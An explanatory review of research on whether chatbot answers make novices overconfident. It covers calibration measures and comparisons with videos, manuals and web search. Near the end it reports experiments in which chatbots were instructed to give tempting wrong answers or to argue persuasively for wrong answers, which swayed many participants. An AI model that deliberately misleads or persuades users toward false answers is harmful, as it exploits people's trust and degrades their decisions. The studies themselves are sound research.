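# Do chatbot answers make non-experts overconfident in unfamiliar technical tasks?

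## Confidence, competence and how the gap between them is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. Many people now use them for technical tasks they have never done before, when they might once have used a manual, a video or a web search. A novice, here meaning someone with little or no training in the task at hand, however skilled elsewhere, can seldom check a chatbot's reply against experience. Testing whether chatbots make novices overconfident means comparing their confidence (how likely they say they are to succeed) with their competence (how often they succeed). Psychologists were measuring this gap decades before chatbots existed, and studies of chatbot users mostly borrow their methods.

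Suppose a woman who has never touched household wiring asks a chatbot how to replace a light switch. It tells her to turn off the circuit at the breaker, confirm with a tester that the wires are dead, note which wire goes to which terminal, and move the wires to the new switch. She follows the steps, and the light turns on and off. She may believe that the answer was right, that she did the job well, and that she could replace the next switch without help.

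Her beliefs that the answer was right, that she did the job correctly and that she could do it alone each need a separate test. An electrician can judge the answer by reading it. Judging the job requires inspecting the switch, because the lamp can work even if the wiring is wrong. If the switch interrupts the neutral wire instead of the live one, it still turns the lamp on and off, but the fitting stays live when the switch is off. Testing whether she could do the job alone requires watching her fit another switch without the chatbot. The three results can differ. She may leave a terminal loose despite good instructions, or notice a wrong step and correct it, and she may do a faultless job but be unable to repeat it a month later.

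Most studies test one of these beliefs. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and the models' internal confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was correct than people's confidence in it. The study measured trust in answers, but not how well people would do a task with them.

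Whether a chatbot improves assisted performance, the result a person achieves while using it, can depend on the measure. In the first experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could choose to see advice that GPT-4 had written in early 2024. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. Plans by people who took the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But only 15% of the advised plans included the removed step, compared with 30% of the others.

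Measuring what a person can do without the chatbot requires a separate test. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in Britain practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an assistant built on the model GPT-OSS-120B, and then gave everyone six new problems to solve without it. During practice, people with the plain assistant got 77% right and people with no AI got 68%. On the test, the figures were 62% and 65%, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Beyond Access* (2026) found a similar pattern among statistics undergraduates. The group with an unrestricted chatbot had the highest average on the fourth practice set, but scored 16 points lower than a group with a guided chatbot on the fourth quiz, which allowed no help (the margin of error just includes zero). Koch (2026) concludes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that an exam that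 permits AI measures the system's capability and the person's judgement together.

### What researchers ask, and when

The timing of a prediction determines what it measures. A prediction made before people receive any help reflects what they expect of AI in general. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to finish simple tasks in 43 seconds with AI but took 86. For working alone, they predicted 99 seconds and took 94. The error cannot have come from reading a persuasive answer, because people made their predictions before seeing one. Maier and colleagues asked for predictions after the practice and before the unaided test, to capture how people judged themselves by then.

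Other researchers ask participants how confident they are after each answer, as a probability that it is right, or ask them at the end to estimate their total score. In an example from Moore and Healy (2008), *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated her score by two. Moore and Healy favour totals because a probability attached to a single answer mixes up overrating one's performance with being too certain of what one knows. But Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that one overall rating can't show whether a person rates everything high or is unable to tell her good answers from her bad ones. Only ratings of many separate answers can distinguish the two.

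Self-efficacy scales ask people how strongly they believe they can carry out a kind of task. They are the easiest measure of confidence to administer, but the hardest to interpret. They usually run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and a 5 on a seven-point scale does not mean a 71% chance of success. As Fleming and Lau note, a stated probability of 0.7 can be checked against how often the person is right, whereas a rating of "4" means little outside its experiment. A self-efficacy scale can therefore show that confidence rose, but not whether it rose too far.

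The wording of a confidence question also affects what it measures. In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to see GPT-4's advice or not, and seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. But the study measured self-confidence by asking "How confident were you in planning this event?", and someone who has just copied out a plan may be rating either the plan or their own skill. Maier and colleagues removed this ambiguity by asking about the ability to do the task "without GenAI".

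### Overconfidence, calibration and sensitivity

With probabilities in hand, the basic measure is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean confidence − mean accuracy

Someone who is 70% sure on average and right half the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If average confidence is lower than accuracy, the person is underconfident. "Overconfidence" also commonly means thinking oneself better than other people, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but still believe they did worse than others.

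A person's average overconfidence can be zero even when her confidence is wrong at every level. Suppose she is 90% sure of half her answers and 50% sure of the rest, and gets 70% right in both halves. Her average confidence equals her overall accuracy, but her confidence is off by 20 points in each half. Calibration captures these errors. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements to which she assigns a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise at every other level. She is overconfident if only 70% of those statements are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

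To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts the answers into bands of stated confidence (60 to 69%, say), works out the share of correct answers in each band, and plots that share against the band's mean confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the line are overconfident. For a single figure one can square the distance between confidence and accuracy in each band and average the squares, weighting each band by its number of answers:

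calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here N is the number of answers, nⱼ the number in band j, fⱼ the confidence stated there and cⱼ the share correct. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The curve needs many answers, so researchers usually pool answers from different people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that when many people answer only a few questions, one or two deceptive questions can distort the overall result.

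Sensitivity describes whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The simplest measure subtracts mean confidence on wrong answers from mean confidence on right ones. Another, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gives 90% to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, and who is right 60% of the time. Her mean confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. That would be useful at the light switch, because she would still know which step to check again despite being too sure of every one.

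Sensitivity is hard to compare between people with and without a chatbot. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition and found that many depend strongly on how well people do at the task. If the chatbot raises accuracy, the sensitivity score may change for that reason alone.

### The comparison the question needs

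People are often overconfident with no AI in sight, so a gap among chatbot users proves little by itself. Nor does a rise in confidence, because competence may have risen as much. What the question needs is a difference between two gaps:

(confidence − accuracy with the chatbot) − (confidence − accuracy with the other source)

A positive result means that the chatbot leaves people more overconfident than the manual, video or search engine would have. Participants should be randomly assigned to a source. When Colombatto and colleagues let people choose, those with less confidence in their own planning asked for advice more often, so the two groups differed before they read any. The result could also be negative. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, a study of diagnostic decisions, people who left judgement to the AI became overconfident, while people who left it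 both memory and judgement became underconfident.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Two groups, only one of which uses a chatbot, each give 100 answers and state their confidence in each one as either 40% or 80%.

| Group | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chatbot | 40% | 80 | 8 | 10% | 30 |
| Without chatbot | 80% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 50 |
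| Without chatbot, all | 48% (mean) | 100 | 14 | 14% | 34 |
| With chatbot | 40% | 20 | 3 | 15% | 25 |
| With chatbot | 80% | 80 | 32 | 40% | 40 |
| With chatbot, all | 72% (mean) | 100 | 35 | 35% | 37 |

Mean confidence is (80 × 40 + 20 × 80) / 100 = 48% without the chatbot and (20 × 40 + 80 × 80) / 100 = 72% with it. Subtracting accuracy (14% and 35%) leaves gaps of 34 and 37 points, so the chatbot widens the gap by 3 points. Yet at each level of confidence, chatbot users are right more often, and their calibration curve is closer to the diagonal.

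The mix of confidence levels explains this result. Both groups overestimate their accuracy more at 80% confidence than at 40%, and the chatbot users give four times as many answers at 80%. If they had kept the other group's mix, with 80 answers at 40% and 20 at 80%, their gap would have been 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 points. Better accuracy at each level therefore reduces the gap by 6 points, but the shift towards high confidence adds 9.

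Sensitivity is also slightly lower with the chatbot, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.63 without it. Mean confidence rises more on wrong answers (from 47% to 70%) than on right ones (from 57% to 77%).

These chatbot users are therefore better calibrated at every level of confidence but more overconfident on average. For someone worried about accidents, a count of errors may matter more than either finding. The chatbot users made fewer errors overall (65 against 86) but more errors at 80% confidence (48 against 14). The example is plausible because Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with chatbots were more confident, more accurate and, at moderate to high confidence, better calibrated than novices with the internet alone, though both groups were overconfident.

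### What a more accurate model changes

Now give the same people a better chatbot and let them state exactly the same confidence as before. Suppose 8 of the 20 answers at 40% are now correct, and 56 of the 80 answers at 80%. Accuracy rises from 35% to 64%, mean confidence stays at 72%, and the gap shrinks from 37 points to 8. Measured against the group without a chatbot, the difference swings from 3 points wider to 26 points narrower. With a model good enough to bring accuracy to 90%, these people would be underconfident by 18 points. Their judgement has not improved at all. The answers caught up with their confidence, which is why a finding of overconfidence with a model from 2023 cannot simply be carried over to one from 2026. (Confidence may of course rise with the better model. At a mean of 95% the gap would be 31 points.)

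Psychologists knew about this dependence on difficulty long before chatbots. They call it the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the effect comes from how the gap is calculated. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy produces an equal and opposite error in the gap. If people are 75% confident and would be right 75% of the time in the long run, but get only 70% right on a small set of questions, they look overconfident by 5 points. Moore and Healy add a psychological reason, which is that people who are unsure how they did move their estimate towards the score they expected beforehand. Someone who expected five out of ten will tend to overestimate a score of three and underestimate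 a score of nine. On either account, a chatbot that makes a hard task easy should shrink measured overconfidence without giving anyone a better sense of their own limits.

None of this measures unaided ability. Suppose the people in the example learned nothing from the chatbot and would get 14 of 100 answers right without it. If they are still 72% confident when working alone, they are overconfident by 58 points, whether the chatbot had helped them get 35 answers right or 64. If they recognise how much of the work the chatbot did and put their chances at 20%, they are overconfident by only 6 points.

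A better model might also teach better, but only testing people without the model can show whether it does. Maier and colleagues come close to testing an assistant that makes no errors, since every number theirs stated in the final checks before the study was correct. Participants' practice scores rose, but their scores without the assistant did not.

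## What manuals, videos and web search do to confidence

People overestimated what they had learned from videos and web pages well before chatbots existed, and those errors are the baseline for judging a chatbot. Psychologists have studied video and web search in some detail, but written instructions much less. Most of their experiments concern what people think they could do unaided after watching a video or closing the browser.

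Video matters because many people start there. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked 500 people which aid they would turn to first when learning a new skill, and 63% chose watching someone else do it, while 24% chose reading instructions. Asked which aid works best, 72% picked watching and 12% picked reading.

### Video compared with written instructions

Kardas and O'Brien then compared videos with written instructions directly, using the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. They showed 1,003 people a picture of a laid table and asked them to imagine a single attempt without practice. People rated their chances from 1 (no chance at all) to 7 (certain to succeed). Before rating, some watched a video of a man doing the trick, some read step-by-step instructions, and some had only a loading screen and time to think. Each of these lasted either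 5 or 60 seconds, so people who watched the video saw the trick either once or 20 times.

| Preparation | Mean rating after 5 seconds | Mean rating after 60 seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.12 | 3.91 | +0.79 |
| Written instructions | 3.01 | 3.14 | +0.13 |
| Thinking only | 2.53 | 2.51 | −0.02 |

Only the increase for video was larger than chance would easily produce. The small increase for readers is surprising, because five seconds is hardly enough to read a set of instructions. Readers who had a full minute must have learned more about the trick, and they said they had received much more information, but they felt barely more able to do it. Viewers reported a similar increase in information and did feel more able.

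The participants didn't try pulling a tablecloth, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the viewers were overconfident or the readers underconfident. Finding out requires a task that people can attempt.

### Predicted and actual performance

In three experiments, Kardas and O'Brien had people watch a short clip either once or 20 times in a row. In the first, 193 people saw someone hit the bull's-eye in darts. Some then predicted their score for one throw, from 0 to 100, while others threw a dart. In the second, 100 people watched a moonwalk, predicted how strangers would rate their attempt from 1 to 10, and then tried it on camera. The third used an online game in which players traced a maze on a trackpad with the movements reversed. The 270 participants predicted how closely they would match the path, then played the game.

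| Task | Viewings | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (points) | 1 | 34.2 | 26.8 | 7.4 |
| Darts (points) | 20 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Moonwalk (rating out of 10) | 1 | 3.17 | 3.57 | −0.40 |
| Moonwalk (rating out of 10) | 20 | 4.51 | 3.34 | 1.17 |
| Online game (% match) | 1 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| Online game (% match) | 20 | 67.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 |

Extra viewings raised people's predictions of their own performance in all three tasks but did not reliably change their performance in any of them. Watching 20 times instead of once widened the gap between predicted and actual performance by 15 points at darts and by 10 in the game. People who had watched the moonwalk once predicted their own performance roughly correctly. Of those who had watched it 20 times, 58% said afterwards that they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched it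 once.

The moonwalk result has a weakness. Just before predicting their scores, the dancers were reminded how many times they had seen the clip and that other people had seen it more or less often. Someone who knows she has watched it 20 times as often as some others may well predict a higher score for that reason alone. The darts experiment included no such reminder and produced the same pattern, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the reminder.

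A larger limitation is that these clips lasted between three and eight seconds and showed a skilled performance rather than a lesson. A tutorial that slows down to show the thrower's grip might teach something. Kardas and O'Brien also measured only a first attempt, straight after watching, and they allow that frequent viewers might learn faster once they start to practise. None of these experiments tested assisted performance, such as mending a tap with the video running beside the sink.

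### Seeing the steps without feeling them

Kardas and O'Brien think viewers become overconfident because they learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. Someone watching a juggler can follow the order of the throws but can't feel the weight of the pins or the timing of the catch. Each viewing makes the steps clearer, which people take as a sign that they are getting better.

One experiment tested whether seeing the steps matters by showing 400 people the tablecloth video either whole or cropped to hide the performer. With the performer visible, people rated how much they had learned at 2.15 on a seven-point scale after one viewing and 2.95 after 20. With him cropped out, the ratings were 1.83 and 2.07, a difference small enough to be chance. Both versions ended with the dishes still standing, so repeatedly seeing the trick succeed was not enough to produce the effect.

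An experiment with 145 visitors to a science museum in Chicago tested the other part of the explanation, about how the steps feel. The visitors watched a person juggle three bowling pins 20 times and rated what they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them. Others spent the minute writing out how the juggler did it, or reading a pin's dimensions and weight (3.5 pounds). Holding the pins cut ratings of learning from 3.06 to 2.23. Ratings barely changed after writing an explanation (2.74 before, 2.69 after) or reading the measurements (2.92 before, 2.79 after).

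These visitors did not think they could juggle well. Those who went on to hold the pins rated their ability at 1.85 out of 7 before touching them and 1.40 afterwards. Their main mistake was overestimating how much the video had helped them.

The explanation fits wiring and laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies in manual skill. It fits programming less well, because typing a line of code feels much the same whether the line is right or wrong. If novices become overconfident about code, the cause is probably something else.

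### Confidence from a video that teaches nothing

A video can raise confidence even when it contains no usable instruction. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine being the only person who could land a small plane after its pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing that a retired airline pilot who had taught other pilots called "100% useless". The video was just under four minutes long and was filmed from behind the pilots, whose hands were mostly out of sight.

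In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had seen the video rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29 for those who hadn't seen it. Confidence that they could land as well as a pilot was 25 with the video and 16 without. An experienced pilot put the real chance of surviving at 10 to 15%. A confidence scale isn't quite a probability scale, and this is one pilot's guess, but if the comparison is roughly fair, people were overconfident even without the video, and watching it made them more so.

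In a second experiment with 582 people, the researchers varied which question came first, and the effect depended on the order. When people began with the question about surviving, the video again raised that rating, from 29 to 39. When they began by comparing themselves with a pilot, the rating was 29 without the video and 30 with it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a single question can remove this kind of confidence. People in both groups already said that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise (about 4.5 on a five-point scale). They seem not to have applied this to themselves until they were asked to compare themselves with a pilot.

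Subtitles can have a similar effect. *Increased Semantic Context Inflates Subjective, but Not Objective, Understanding of Foreign Language* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people who heard a foreign language with subtitles expected to understand more of it in new situations than people who heard it without them. Their actual understanding was no better, because they had credited themselves with some of the understanding that the subtitles provided.

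There is less evidence about manuals, but written instructions can also raise people's confidence. Jordan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought the same recipe would be easier to follow, and the same exercise routine easier to do, when the text was in a readable typeface.

### Knowing the steps and knowing how it works

People can follow instructions correctly and still overestimate how well they understand what they are working on. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

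*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, with each step causing the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they used the scale again, they rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the capitals of countries), the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

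That difference may explain why writing had no effect on the people who had watched the juggler. They were describing a procedure they had just seen 20 times, and a procedure is easier to write down than a mechanism. They could write a good list of steps without finding a gap in their knowledge, because they lacked only the skill to carry the steps out.

The illusion may arise partly because people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce what it does. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, the woman replacing her light switch can know which wire goes to which terminal without knowing why the switch must interrupt the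 live wire. For an ordinary switch, that may be all she needs. If something in the wall is unusual, she needs the explanation too, and she may not realise she lacks it.

Explanations can make overconfidence worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) reviews evidence that learners are especially prone to overrate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They follow what they can observe and assume they also understand the processes underlying it.

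### Searching and reading

Web search may lead people to count what they can look up as something they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil gave people questions such as how a zip works or why the moon has phases. Half looked up the answers online, and half received the text they would have found. Everyone then rated how well they could explain quite different topics without outside help, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

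The choice of unrelated topics makes this a strong test. Reading about zips, by either route, teaches nobody about the topics in the second part, so the searchers' higher ratings can't reflect better knowledge of them. Across nine experiments, the effect appeared even when the search had turned up nothing useful. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people who are searching lose track of where their own knowledge ends and the internet's begins. (Researchers have since run versions of these experiments with chatbots.)

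Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the comparison in four experiments. People who searched for explanations again rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Two of the experiments ruled out one possible cause, the pictures that web pages have and plain text lacks. In the last experiment, some people did not search but saw a ready-made list of results, with the usual snippets of text from each page, before reading the explanations. They ended up as confident as the people who had searched.

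Eliseev and Marsh think the snippets preview the full page, so it feels familiar when people reach it, and they mistake this familiarity for knowledge. If so, the boost comes from how search engines display results, not from the act of searching. This explains confidence about the topic on the page well, but it is harder to see how it would raise confidence about topics nobody had looked up, or why a useless search would have the same effect, as Fisher and his colleagues found. Both processes may be at work.

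Searching can also lower confidence. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age* (Eliseev, 2022) reports nine experiments in which the effect on confidence depended on how easy the search felt. Looking up explanations felt easy and made people more confident. When looking up translations or solving word-search puzzles felt difficult, people became less confident in what they knew. Searching did not improve learning in these experiments and sometimes harmed it.

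Some studies have tested whether searchers' confidence is justified. *Information without knowledge* reports five experiments in which people studied for a quiz by either searching for the material or receiving it directly. The searchers scored lower but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. The British Psychological Society describes another study in which people took one test with Google's help and then predicted their score on a second test without it. They predicted higher scores than people who had taken the first test without Google, but did no better.

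These search experiments concerned knowing and explaining, and nobody in them had to wire or repair anything. The results therefore apply most directly to people's belief that they understand a subject, and only by analogy to their belief that they could do a practical task.

### What each source leaves to the user

The sources also differ in how much work they leave to the user. With a manual, the woman with the light switch has to find the right page and decide whether it covers her kind of switch. With videos, she has to choose among many clips and match what is on the screen to what is in her wall. A web search gives her a list of pages, and if two disagree, she has to pick one or reconcile them. In every case she must adapt general instructions to her own house.

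Unlike manuals, videos and web search, a chatbot finds the material, chooses what to include, combines it into one set of steps and fits them to the case the user describes. The user still has to describe the case correctly, do the work and check it. A chatbot also can't show a skilled person doing the task as a video can, which may be one reason novices doing laboratory work have rated videos above chatbots.

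Chatbots spare people the work of finding answers, which could raise or lower their confidence. Finding things takes effort, and effort can remind people of what they don't know. In NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), Fisher argued that search encourages people to treat online knowledge as their own because, unlike books or debates with other people, it is nearly effortless and never makes them admit ignorance. Using a chatbot takes even less effort. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as answers from search engines and AI become easier to get. On the other hand, seeing a list of search results was enough to raise confidence in Eliseev and Marsh's last experiment. If confidence is inflated because people glimpse the answer in advance, a chatbot that shows no such list might inflate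 it less than a search engine does.

Choosing and combining sources can also expose uncertainty. A novice who finds two web pages with different advice about the same switch learns that the matter is less simple than either page suggests. With a single chatbot answer, she learns of the disagreement only if the answer mentions it.

Adapting instructions to their own situation may be the task that non-experts lose the most by handing to a chatbot. If a manual's diagram shows two wires and the box in the wall has three, the mismatch is a reason to stop, even for someone who doesn't know what the third wire does. A chatbot can write steps for three wires, and with a good description or a photograph those steps may well be right. But if the user describes the wires wrongly and the chatbot doesn't catch the mistake, the steps will match the description, and the user will have no diagram to show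 that the actual wiring is different.

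## How a fluent answer makes people trust the answer

Someone with no diagram or experience to check a chatbot's answer against has to judge it by how it reads. Easy prose, a long explanation, a firm tone, neatly numbered steps and agreement with the reader's own hunch can all make an answer seem right, whether or not it is. Psychologists call the first of these fluency, meaning how easily people read and understand a text, regardless of whether it is true. The readable typeface that made a recipe look easier to follow worked through fluency.

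When a person writes instructions, clear wording is some evidence that they know the task. A neighbour who has never changed a light switch will probably hesitate or run out of things to say, so a page of clear steps suggests that the writer has done the job. A language model can write equally clear steps when it is wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that AI tools might be making fewer errors, but that their wrong answers were still polished and very confident. Fewer errors would make it safer to trust an answer, but a novice would still need a way to spot the wrong ones.

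### Length and a tone of certainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested whether explanations help readers spot errors. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the highest probability among the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

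The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly above the 0.5 expected from chance.

A second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, varied the length and tone of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The barest replies had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted short explanations more than bare replies, and long explanations more than short ones. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare replies.

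Tone had a strong effect too. People were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in "I am somewhat sure" and least confident in "I am not sure". That is a sensible way to read those phrases, but here the researchers had varied the tone without regard to whether the answer was right. (If a chatbot sounded doubtful only when it was likely to be wrong, the same habit would help people.)

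One of the physics questions was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. In one short, confident version of its answer, GPT-3.5 correctly said velocity, but explained that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum. A reader who knows no physics has little basis for judging this answer, because a wrong one would look much the same, with a firm claim and a reason for it.

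Even so, these readers were usually wise to follow the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations are convincing. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after producing an answer, so it may generate whatever text best fits that answer. They did not test either idea in their experiments.

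Numbered steps may increase trust the way length does, though these experiments didn't vary the layout. If the woman with the light switch can follow each step, she may feel she has checked that the instructions are correct, even though she only knows that they are clear.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A novice who can't judge an answer could still decline to rely on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

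The researchers wanted bad advice because people can sensibly follow good advice without having stopped thinking. In experiment 1a, people who asked for advice got a live reply from the model. The later experiments used its saved replies, and in experiment 4 people saw the advice without asking for it. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

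| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

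AI advice reduced "don't know" answers most in experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%. In the combined groups with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when there was. In their abstract, Marcoccia and colleagues write that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the groups playing for money. In the other groups it was about two and a half times as high with AI. (The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the 44%, 27% and 76% figures as one comparison, but they come from different experiments.)

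If we read the scale as a percentage, people who had no AI and nothing at stake were overconfident by about 2 points (29.6 minus 28), compared with about 66 points for people with AI (75.9 minus 10).

Having money at stake helped a little. People asked for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4, in experiment 2, and 4.5, down from 5.3, in experiment 3), and the share of answers that people with AI got right rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. In experiments 3 and 4, people with AI also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without it. Declining so rarely cost them money. In experiment 4, people with AI and money at stake got 14% of questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong, losing an average of about six and a half cents a question. Those without AI lost less than one cent a question.

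Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply, but they didn't test this because they never compared fluent advice with clumsy advice. People may instead have copied the advice simply because they had an answer box to fill in. That is plausible when a mistake carries no penalty, but harder to reconcile with the confidence ratings or with people's willingness to risk losing money.

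These experiments show that people can become more confident after getting an answer, even a wrong one. They don't show how often this harms people, because the researchers picked trivia questions that their model would get wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants who trusted one of those models just as much would have answered many more questions correctly.

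### When the advice is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and used a chatbot that was right about half the time. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

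In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Those working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

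Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of anyway, and some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot raised people's overall confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers increased. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points. With the chatbot, they were overconfident by about 26 points, since their average accuracy was about 51%. The chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by only about 6 points, far less than in the film experiment.

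Based on the same figures, if the chatbot were always right and users' confidence stayed at 77%, their accuracy would be 71%. The gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink to 6 points, much smaller than for people working alone. If the chatbot were right about two times in three, its users would be as overconfident as people working alone. This is a rough calculation for one set of puzzles, but it shows that a chatbot can make mistakes fairly often without making its users more overconfident.

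People might not notice a chatbot's mistakes. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked 450 people to rate their confidence after each puzzle. People were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result among medical students. After misleading AI explanations, the students' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether their diagnoses were right.

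Half of the people in that third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

### Explanations and feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment and compared answers with and without explanations. People first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered those again. The researchers told the assistant to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen, whether it was right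 or wrong.

In the third experiment, the last question for each of 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Among students who had a conversation with GPT-4.5, which argued for the wrong answer, 42% switched to it. Among those who saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched.

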